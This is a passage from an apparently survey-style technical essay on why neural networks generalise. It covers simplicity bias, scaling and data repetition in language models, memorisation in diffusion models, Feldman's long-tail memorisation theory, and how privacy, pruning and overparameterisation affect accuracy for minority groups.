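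These results support the second premise for the compressed networks they cover. They support it less strongly for ordinary networks that fit their training data perfectly, because most of the bounds apply to specially compressed networks or to language models with a training loss well above zero.

### Why simplicity should help at all

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a preference for simple functions cannot help on every problem. In the binary-digit task, once 64 of the 128 labels are known, there are $2^{64}$ ways to complete the rest. If all of these completions are equally likely, every learning method gets half the remaining labels right on average. A preference for simple functions therefore helps only if simple completions occur more often in practice than they would if all completions were equally likely.

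This fits the poor results that Mingard and colleagues got on very complicated functions. The published version of their paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), attributes the success of deep networks to structured data combined with a bias towards simple functions. Wilson agrees that both are needed. He cites Goldblum and colleagues, who found that neural networks and real-world data both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and he thinks this is why one kind of network can succeed on many different problems.

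The preference can also be too strong. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features of the training data. Such a solution may do well on held-out data but fail when conditions change. This doesn't contradict the bounds above, which apply only to new data from the same source as the training data. But it means that a network can have a short description without having learned the intended concept.

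### The explanatory gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the appeal to simplicity obscures a shift in what "simple" describes. Classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, meaning its limited capacity. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of the single model that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single models.

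A class of classifiers can be small even if none of its members is simple. Suppose we write down a thousand completely irregular classifiers before seeing any data. With 50,000 examples, the gap between training and test error is guaranteed to be less than one percentage point for all of them, because there are so few candidates.

The simplicity of a single model also depends on the language used to describe it. Writing the earlier two-point polynomial in powers of $1 - x$ instead of $x$, with the same doubling penalty, changes the prediction at $x = 0.5$ from 0.33 to 0.67, even though the available functions and the data are the same. A rule that prefers simple functions is therefore incomplete without a choice of language, and that choice is part of the inductive bias. On this view, the third premise is a substantive assumption about the problem, although the name "Occam's razor" makes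 it look like a general principle of method.

PAC-Bayes bounds attach a guarantee to an individual model, so they seem to be a counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior. The bounds don't explain why the models should have short descriptions. In their 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues appeal to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, which Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the kind of assumption that needs defending.

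They consider three ways to close the gap, without endorsing any of them:

- **The world is simple.** Some philosophers treat a preference for simple laws as a basic principle of reasoning. But if the success of machine learning is our evidence that the world is simple, we cannot also use the world's simplicity to explain that success.
- **People make the data simple.** Collecting, sorting and labelling data may leave patterns that a machine can find easily. This is plausible for curated photographs, but less so for text gathered from the internet with little selection.
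- **The assumption holds locally.** Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have particular statistical regularities, including similar structure at different scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. An account like this is easier to test, but it gives up the claim to a general theory, and the useful preference may not be for simplicity in every domain.

### How a defender can reply

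A defender can point out that the countable-hypothesis bound holds for any prior chosen before seeing the data, so it doesn't assume a simple world. If the prior suits the problem badly, the trained model has a long description and the bound is loose. We can check the description's length directly, and the guarantee follows if it is short. The bound works for the same reason as the classical one, since at most $2^L$ models can have descriptions of $L$ bits or fewer, so the models with short descriptions form a small class that we fixed in advance.

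Classical theory also depended on the data to explain low test error. A small class of models guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but the test error is low only if the class contains a good model for the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this. They also observe that Wilson's theorem is essentially a form of the classical rule of adding a complexity penalty to the training error. The old and new theories therefore differ less sharply when the new theory uses compression bounds than when it appeals only to smoothness or short weight vectors. Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection seems right in the second case.

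Wilson answers the problem of language with the invariance theorem. A compiler can translate one programming language into another, so a model's Kolmogorov complexity in the two languages differs by at most the length of the compiler. He puts this at kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of training data. But for CIFAR-10, one extra kilobyte raises the limit on the gap for the 1,440-bit model from 10 to about 26 percentage points. The theorem also sets no general limit on the length of the compiler, which can be very long if one of the languages is contrived.

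Part of the dispute is factual. Better compression could show whether the perfect fits that ordinary training finds have short descriptions, and experiments can test how often a preference for simplicity helps outside images and text. The rest of the dispute would remain even if someone compressed a perfectly fitted CIFAR-10 network to 1,440 bits. Wilson could then explain that the network predicts well because it fits the data and has a short description, but Sterkenburg and colleagues would still ask why a short description that fits the data existed. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their own work gives evidence that language models have low complexity but does not explain why.

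## Whether language and diffusion models fit their data perfectly

Most of the theory so far concerns models that fit every training example, as small image classifiers usually do. Large language models usually don't, and neither do most diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. How much of the theory applies to them depends on how many times training repeats the data and when it stops.

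### One pass over a huge text

A language model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, is zero only if the model gives every token in the training text a probability of 1. But text is hard to predict. After "She opened the", the next word could be "door", "letter" or "window". As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the standard Chinchilla scaling law predicts that a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens has a loss on new text of

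$$E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The last two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, but $E$, the unpredictability of the text itself, doesn't. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates $E$ at about 1.9 nats from fitted curves.

A model could get below the floor on its training text by memorising it, since almost every long passage occurs only once and has only one continuation, but a single pass gives it little chance to do so. The model has not seen each batch before, so the loss on that batch is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, and its gradient is on average the gradient of the test loss. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) concludes that a learner with an endless supply of fresh examples is performing SGD on its test error. The training loss recorded during the pass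 is therefore nearly equal to the test loss.

Explicit regularisation has little overfitting to prevent when a model sees its training data only once. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) reported no overfitting in a single pass and found that regularisation only slowed training. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without dropout were better at predicting text, at grammar and, after fine-tuning, at answering questions. The generalisation gap is small in single-pass training without any preference among perfect fits, but this does not explain why the loss on new text falls as far as it does.

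### How much a model can store

A model may also be too small to memorise its training text, however many times it trains on it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in bits in *How much do language models memorize?* They count a passage as memorised to the extent that the trained model can compress it further than a reference model that captures only general patterns. Completing a sum correctly doesn't count as memorisation if the reference model can do it too.

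They first trained small transformers on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. As they added strings, the total information stored in the model rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the weights raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

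At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights can store 3.6 billion bits. If general patterns leave about 2 nats (2.9 bits) of uncertainty per token, the model can memorise about 1.2 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla recipe, it would train on about 20 tokens per weight, or 20 billion tokens, which contain about 58 billion bits of unpredictable detail. This is 16 times the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, for which the same calculation gives a factor of about 1,500. Such models are not overparameterised, because they have far too few weights to fit their training text exactly.

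The capacity estimate depends on the experiment. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and got about 0.8 bits. These lower figures strengthen the conclusion, and a higher one could hardly overturn it, since 20 tokens per weight contain about 58 bits of detail, more than a 32-bit weight can hold.

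Morris and colleagues then trained models on different amounts of deduplicated web text. Test loss rose as the information content of the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once it exceeded that capacity. This is double descent, with the threshold measured in bits. They mention that this may happen because a model without room to store passages separately has to share information between them. In the earlier experiments with models of increasing size, the second descent occurred among models that fit their data perfectly. Large language models are on the other side of the peak, where the data exceeds their capacity and classical theory already expects training and test error to be close.

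A model can still recite particular passages. A thousand passages of 1,000 tokens each would take up less than 0.1% of the capacity of the billion-weight model. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that models recall more passages as they get larger and as passages appear more often in the training text. Large models can memorise a passage after one exposure. But the scaling law of Morris and colleagues predicts that, with 100 or more training tokens per weight, a model's loss on an average training passage can't be used to tell whether the passage was in the training set. Correct completion doesn't prove memorisation either, because with enough deduplicated text, their models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen.

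### Repeating the data

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers therefore increasingly train on the same text more than once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as training on an equal amount of new text. Their formula gives each further pass less value but never predicts that repetition will make a model worse. Kim and colleagues note that the 2023 study fitted this formula without most of the runs that overfitted.

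Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty to the Chinchilla law instead. In its simplest form it is

$$P \times R \times \frac{N}{U},$$

where $R$ is the number of extra passes, $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $P$ is a fitted constant. Larger models and smaller datasets both make repetition more harmful. They tested a more detailed version with 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The 2023 formula recommended 950 million weights and seven passes, which gave a test loss of 2.96 nats. Theirs recommended 2.2 billion weights and three passes, which gave 2.88.

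Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half a fresh token after four or five passes when the total number of training tokens was at most 20 per weight, and after about ten passes at 300 per weight. In about a quarter of the runs they could compare, repetition left the model worse than a single pass over the same text. Repeating each part of the text several times in a row, instead of going through the whole text each time, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

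The amount of harm also depends on regularisation. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the data raised the test loss even as the training loss kept falling, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay for these two sizes was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. When they tuned weight decay, step size and number of passes for each model size, test loss fell steadily as the models grew. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues had proved a similar result for ridge regression.

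The best loss with the usual weight decay was 3.75. Extrapolating the tuned results to infinitely large models gave 3.43, and averaging the outputs of infinitely many such models gave 3.17. These limits are estimates, but an actual ensemble of five models did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much data. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced their penalty constant by about 70%.

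Weak regularisation can also distort comparisons between methods. Some studies had found that text-diffusion models, which fill in randomly masked tokens, learn more from repeated data than ordinary language models do. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this with 100 million distinct tokens and the usual weight decay. The diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42 respectively, so most of the diffusion model's advantage had come from under-regularising the ordinary model. Masking still helped a little, since training an ordinary model on masked copies of the text as well as the originals helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct data.

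Label noise is a plausible reason why fitting the training data closely does more harm to language models than to CIFAR-10 classifiers. Few CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, but the next token in a text is often unpredictable even to the best possible model, so fitting every token exactly means memorising a large amount of noise. The loss also heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1%, its loss on that token is 6.9 nats.

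### Many passes over a few examples

Fine-tuning often does lead to a perfect fit. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained language models on worked solutions to problems, keeping the number of updates fixed at 51,200. They could use 51,200 solutions once, or fewer solutions several times. These are the results for Olmo3-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, averaged over two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions:

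| Passes | Solutions | Training tokens predicted correctly | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% |

With more passes over the training data, loss on held-out solutions rose, normally a sign of overfitting, but accuracy on the test problems improved. The improvement stopped at about the point where the model had memorised its training set. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29.1% accuracy with eight passes and fell to 12.4% with 128. Part of the gain came from finishing more answers. Olmo3-7B completed only 24% of its answers after one pass and about 89% after 32. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

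*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also found that, for the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000. But the benefit can be fragile. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), later fine-tuning damaged reasoning more in a model that had seen the same solutions many times than in one that had seen 4,480 different solutions once. Five updates on new reasoning problems recovered almost all of the loss, so the ability had been suppressed rather than erased.

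Reinforcement learning gives clearer evidence of improvement after training accuracy has levelled off. The model generates several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on a single problem in this way, and repeated the experiment with different problems. Training on one of these problems raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

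Accuracy on that training problem levelled off before step 100, but average test accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 9.9 percentage points between steps 500 and 2,000. When the model trained on a different problem, about wind pressure on a sail, average test accuracy rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Eventually the model wrote multilingual gibberish around its solution to the training problem, but it still answered test problems normally. Wang and colleagues distinguish this improvement from grokking because it came mainly from rewarding correct answers, not from weight decay.

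The model probably didn't learn much mathematics from one problem. It could already do nearly all of the steps in the wind-pressure problem. With some training problems, much of the improvement may have come from putting answers in the required format. Encouraging more varied outputs alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27 points.

### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

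To train a diffusion model, we add random noise to training images and teach a network to predict the noise, or equivalently the original image. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. For a noisy input $x$, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error on the training set is a weighted average of the training images $x_i$. Ignoring a rescaling of the images, the weights are proportional to

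$$e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the training set has two one-pixel images, with brightness 0 and 1, and the noisy input is 0.6. With $\sigma = 1$, the prediction is 0.52, a blend of both images. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it is 0.99995. As the noise shrinks, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight, so the process ends at a copy of that image.

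A model that exactly minimised its training loss would therefore never produce anything new. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) studied why real models produce new images. They trained a network with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

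Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images $n$. The model began to copy training images only after about $300n$ steps. With 1,000 images, it therefore generates good new faces between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 images it does so until about 3 million. Wider networks reached both points sooner. The delay before copying also grew in proportion to $n$ when every step used the whole training set, so it isn't simply due to seeing each image less often.

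Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay by splitting the exact minimiser into two parts. One is smooth and nearly the same for any large sample of faces, while the other varies sharply around the individual training images. Gradient descent learns the smooth part first. They derive this for a random-feature model with Gaussian data. Training in this model splits into independent directions, each learned in a time inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues form two separate groups. The model generates good samples once it has learned the directions with large eigenvalues, which takes a time that doesn't depend on $n$. It memorises the data as it learns those with small eigenvalues, which takes a time proportional to $n$. If $n$ exceeds the number of weights, the model can't memorise the data even with unlimited training.

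The face experiments used networks with only 1 to 16 million weights, but *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the same order of events in the image generator Stable Diffusion and in text-diffusion models. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that most practical datasets are so large that memorisation would take longer than any reasonable training run. This describes typical outputs, however, and Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images.

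In the theory of *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026), the network's training loss falls to nearly zero long before it begins to copy its training images. The network achieves this low loss with narrow bumps around those images. Until it begins copying, it then generates neither realistic new samples nor training images. The bumps resemble the spikes in benign overfitting, but here the rest of the function is too poor to generate good images.

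### Which results need a perfect fit

The benign overfitting theorems, the volume hypothesis and the results about which exact fit gradient descent selects all assume that the model fits its training data perfectly, so they don't cover a language model trained for a single pass or a diffusion model that stops training before it memorises. Even in simple cases, good prediction doesn't require fitting the data, since a linear model trained with one pass of SGD can predict well while fitting its training labels very badly.

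Results about the course of training carry over more easily. In both matrix factorisation and diffusion models, gradient descent learns some patterns much faster than others, so when training stops determines which patterns the model has learned. Tuned regularisation helps language models trained on repeated text, as it does ridge regression. Bounds based on description length hold at any level of training loss, so they already give guarantees for language models.

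Perfect fits remain common in fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already predicts well. In a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point, so starting from a good model limits how much the fit can change. Something similar may explain why memorising 400 solutions did Olmo3-7B so little harm. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause open, and the smaller model's sharp decline suggests that starting from a good model isn't always enough.

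## Why fitting rare examples can lower test error

Memorising 400 worked solutions did a large language model little harm, and in some cases memorising examples makes a model more accurate. For example, if a training set contains only one picture of an unusual kind of frog, a network that doesn't fit that picture will probably misclassify other pictures of that kind of frog too.

### A score for memorisation

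To measure memorisation, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares training with and without an example. The memorisation score of example $i$, with input $x_i$ and training label $y_i$, is

$$\Pr_{\text{trained with } i}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{\text{trained without } i}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained network and the probabilities cover the randomness of training, such as the starting weights.

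Suppose a network that interpolates its training set would label a picture of an ordinary green frog correctly 99% of the time if that picture were left out of training. The picture's score is then 0.01. A picture of a bright blue frog taken from below might be labelled correctly only 10% of the time if it were left out, which gives it a score of 0.9. The network fits both pictures but has memorised only the blue frog. A truck mislabelled "frog" would also score close to 1, so a high score doesn't show whether a label is correct.

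Feldman shows that, in expectation, the average memorisation score over a training set equals the generalisation gap. The small Inception network in the randomisation test would therefore have an average score of about 0.14 when trained on true labels and 0.9 when trained on random ones.

### The only example of its type

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of types. The bird class, for instance, includes many species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few types are common, and many others, the long tail, are rare. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each type in advance, and it can't reliably label a type unless the training data includes an example.

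Suppose there are 1,000 rare types, each with a frequency of 0.0005, so that together they make up half of all cases. In a training set of 1,000 examples, each type appears 0.5 times on average. The probability that a given type appears exactly once is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.0005 \times 0.9995^{999} \approx 0.303.$$

| Appearances in the training set | Number of types | Share of test cases |
|---|---|---|
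| None | 606 | 30% |
| One | 303 | 15% |
| Two or more | 90 | 4.5% |

A learner that fits the 303 single examples can get another 15% of test cases right. With two equally likely classes, guessing would get half of those cases right, so not fitting the single examples adds about 7.6 percentage points to the test error.

If the training set also contains 300 outliers, such as blurred pictures of a kind that will never appear again, fitting them won't lower test error. But each outlier is the only example of its type, like the useful rare examples, so the learner can't distinguish the two and has to fit both to get the benefit.

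Fitting an example that is the only one of its type can help even when some of these examples are mislabelled. If 10% of them have the wrong one of two labels, copying the label is right 90% of the time, while guessing is right 50% of the time. Fitting them all still lowers the test error by about 6 points. This benefit doesn't extend to wrong labels on common types, because other examples show the correct label. Feldman notes that memorising such a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm, so his argument doesn't conflict with the finding that networks trained on many randomly flipped labels make more errors.

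For correctly labelled data, Feldman proved that a learner's expected test error exceeds the best that any method could achieve with the same data by at least

$$\tau \times (\text{expected number of single examples it gets wrong}),$$

where $\tau$ is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. In the example above, $\tau$ is 0.0005, and 303 mistakes cost 15 points. Feldman's own example has 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, and the $i$-th most common type has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones of their type. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the single examples does about 7 points worse.

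Not fitting rare examples raises test error by an amount that depends on how many types of example have a frequency of around $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Much more common types appear many times in the training data, and much rarer ones hardly matter for test error. Benign overfitting theorems show that fitting noise can be harmless, but Feldman points out that methods that don't interpolate do just as well on the problems those theorems cover. His theorem gives a reason why fitting would be necessary.

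The argument also works only if fitting one example of a rare type, such as a blue frog, helps the network recognise others. Feldman proves that this happens for some linear classifiers in high dimensions, and expects it in deep networks because they partly resemble such classifiers and nearest-neighbour methods.

Arpit and colleagues had earlier concluded that learning doesn't need memorisation, because they found that some regularisation made networks worse at fitting random labels without much effect on their test accuracy on true labels. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly but had a test accuracy of at most 78%, so they were still memorising many of those labels.

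### Memorised photographs and the test images they help

Measuring the scores directly would mean retraining a network many times without each example, which takes millions of training runs for 50,000 images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores with far fewer runs. They trained 4,000 ResNets on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. Any given image was included in training for about 2,800 networks and left out for the other 1,200, so they could use the same networks to estimate every image's score by comparing the two groups. They also trained 4,000 networks on MNIST and 2,000 on ImageNet.

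About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than random ones did, even though some had wrong labels. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most random images are easy ones the network doesn't need.

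The theory also predicts that individual training images help networks classify particular test images correctly. To find these pairs of training and test images, Feldman and Zhang calculated how much more often networks got a test image right when a given training image was in their training set. They kept pairs from the same class if this difference was at least 0.15 and the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25.

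| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images matched to only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The images in most pairs looked alike. Feldman and Zhang removed the matched training images, which made up at most 2% of the CIFAR-100 training set, and average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 matched test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those test images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost, so the removed images had improved accuracy almost entirely on the test images they matched, as the theory predicts.

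### How large the benefit is

The benefit seems to be smaller than the amount of memorisation would suggest. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them, about 6%, had a match in the test set. The rest may have helped by less than the threshold for a match, or not at all.

Some of the matches are also artefacts of how people collected the photographs. Feldman and Zhang found that pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. These are fewer than a fifth of the pairs, but they are the ones where memorising the training photograph helps most. A network used on real data collected separately from its training set would have fewer such matches.

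Removing an image also removes everything else the network could have learned from it, so the experiments measure the value of the images rather than the value of fitting their labels exactly. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating these effects by using a form of dropout that confines memorisation to chosen units, then switching those units off. Accuracy on memorised examples fell from 100% to 3%, and the generalisation gap narrowed. But lower training accuracy narrows the gap by itself, so this doesn't show that memorisation was unnecessary.

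Feldman's theory works best when few labels are wrong. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that when there are many errors, memorising them may make a model worse, and says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. However, counting matched pairs could miss some benefits of memorisation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features can also help a model with new combinations of them.

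### When the noise in the inputs is informative

Feldman's theorem doesn't describe how a network trained by gradient descent would use a memorised example. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) studies this in a two-layer ReLU network. Each input has one patch with a feature shared by its whole class and another with random noise. The noise is varying detail in the input, and all the labels are correct.

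Earlier theorems assumed the same kind of noise in every class. Under that assumption, memorising the noise in one frog picture doesn't help the network recognise other frogs, and the network predicts badly if the noise is strong enough compared with the feature. Xu and Chen let the noise vary in different directions for different classes. The noise in one frog picture then resembles the noise in other frog pictures more than the noise in truck pictures, so memorising it can help the network recognise new frogs.

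For class $k$, compared with another class $j$, the benefit depends on the ratio

$$\frac{n_k \times (\text{overlap of class } k\text{'s noise with itself})}{n_j \times (\text{overlap of class } k\text{'s noise with class } j\text{'s})},$$

where $n_k$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of training examples. If the noise in each class varies equally in 100 perpendicular directions and the two classes share 10 of them, the overlaps are 100 and 10. With equal numbers of examples, the ratio is 10. Xu and Chen prove that the error on long-tailed inputs falls exponentially as this ratio grows, once it is large enough. If the ratio and the class feature are both too weak, the network still fits its training data, but its test error stays above a constant.

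With ten times as many examples of class $j$, the ratio here falls to 1. Xu and Chen conclude that adding data to a large class can hurt rare inputs in a small one. But the theorem shows only that the upper bound on the error rises, and the error itself may not.

Their definition of a long-tailed input also assumes part of the result, because it covers inputs whose noise already produces a strong response in the trained network's units for the correct class. The experiments don't have this problem. With five artificial classes and 100 examples of each, the network reached nearly optimal test accuracy from the noise alone when the ratio was high. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Xu and Chen scored each image by how much it added to the variation within its class. Removing high-scoring images, which tended to be scrawled digits and hard-to-classify objects, lowered test accuracy much more than removing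 low-scoring ones. This supports the claim that atypical images are valuable, but doesn't show that networks use them in the way the theorem describes.

### What limits on memorisation cost rare groups

If a network needs memorisation to get rare types of example right, a training method that restricts memorisation should reduce accuracy most on those types. But memorisation doesn't always help a rare group. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) show in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that it can make generalisation worse when a network relies on misleading patterns in the majority of its training examples and memorises the exceptions.

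Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model. At privacy level $\varepsilon$, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance. Suppose a network would label the blue frog correctly 10% of the time without training on it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, training on it can raise this to at most about 27%, so its memorisation score can't exceed about 0.17. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the factor is about 148, which barely limits the score.

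The usual private training method, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise. If the maximum is 1, it shortens a gradient of length 10 by 90% and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. Examples that the network finds hard tend to have longer gradients, so clipping reduces their influence more. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that private training reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. A model that classified faces by gender was already less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap.

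Later results are more mixed. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compared private training at $\varepsilon = 5$ with ordinary training on six datasets. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap between two groups or classes on four. An earlier study had suggested that tuning the settings for private training would solve the problem. In the 2025 tests, tuning narrowed the gap on three datasets but eliminated the extra disparity on only one. Results also differed between fairness measures.

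Differentially private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than others for reasons besides rarity. Demelius and colleagues cite work showing that even an overrepresented group can lose more accuracy if its examples have larger gradients. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes the unequal error to differences in feature strength between groups, as well as to clipping and unequal group sizes.

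*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) links rare examples to memorisation more directly, using coloured MNIST digits. Three quarters of the even digits were red and three quarters of the odd ones blue, so blue even digits and red odd digits were minorities. The paper measured how much adding a test example to the training set affected the model. The estimated lower bound on $\varepsilon$ was 1.145 for a minority example and 0.043 for a majority one. A defence that filtered out easily memorised examples removed more of the minorities than of the majorities, and reduced accuracy more on the minorities.

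Pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller, can also have unequal effects. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* that pruning hardly changed overall accuracy but sharply raised errors on a small set of images, and that underrepresented features suffered most. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) reports their results for a model that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Deleting 95% of its weights raised the false-positive rate by 49.54% for men and by 6.32% for everyone else. The false positives for men are non-blond men labelled as blond, so a failure to memorise the rare blond men doesn't directly explain them.

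The harm from pruning also depends on the method. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that developers could remove up to about 90% of a network's weights without adding bias if they chose which weights to delete across the whole network and fine-tuned it for longer.

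## How a perfect fit can raise error for minority groups

Memorising a picture of a rare frog can help a network recognise similar frogs. But a network can also memorise rare examples as exceptions to a rule that works for most of the training set. It then fits every training example but still misclassifies new members of the rare group.

A perfect fit often raises error for minority groups when the training data contain a spurious correlation. Suppose most pictures of waterbirds show water in the background and most pictures of landbirds show land. The background is a spurious feature because it tracks the label only in these majority groups, while the bird's shape is a core feature because it tracks the label in every group. A network that relies on the background has a low average error but mislabels most waterbirds on land. This failure shows up in the worst-group error, which is the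 highest test error of any group.

### Larger models, lower average error, higher worst-group error

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of different sizes on two datasets. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds cut out and pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the models had to classify as blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious feature in CelebA, because few of the blond people are men. Each combination of label and spurious feature is a group, so each dataset has four groups. The smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds and 1,387 of the 162,770 in CelebA, according to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021).

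Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so small groups have little influence on it. With ordinary training, the largest models had average errors of only 4.6% on CelebA and about 4% on Waterbirds, but worst-group error was high at every size. A standard remedy is reweighting, which divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the training set so that all groups count equally. Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting helped small models much more than large ones:

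| Model and training | Worst-group test error, CelebA | Worst-group test error, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, ordinary training | over 50% | about 44% |
| Best small model, reweighted | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Large models that fit all the data, reweighted | over 60% | 42.4% at best |

The CelebA models were ResNets of different widths, and the Waterbirds models were linear classifiers using different numbers of random features. The best small models did not fit their training data perfectly, with errors of 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds for training examples from their worst groups. The large models fitted every training picture, including those of blond men in CelebA, and had lower average test error than the small ones. However, the large CelebA models misclassified more than half of the new pictures of blond men.

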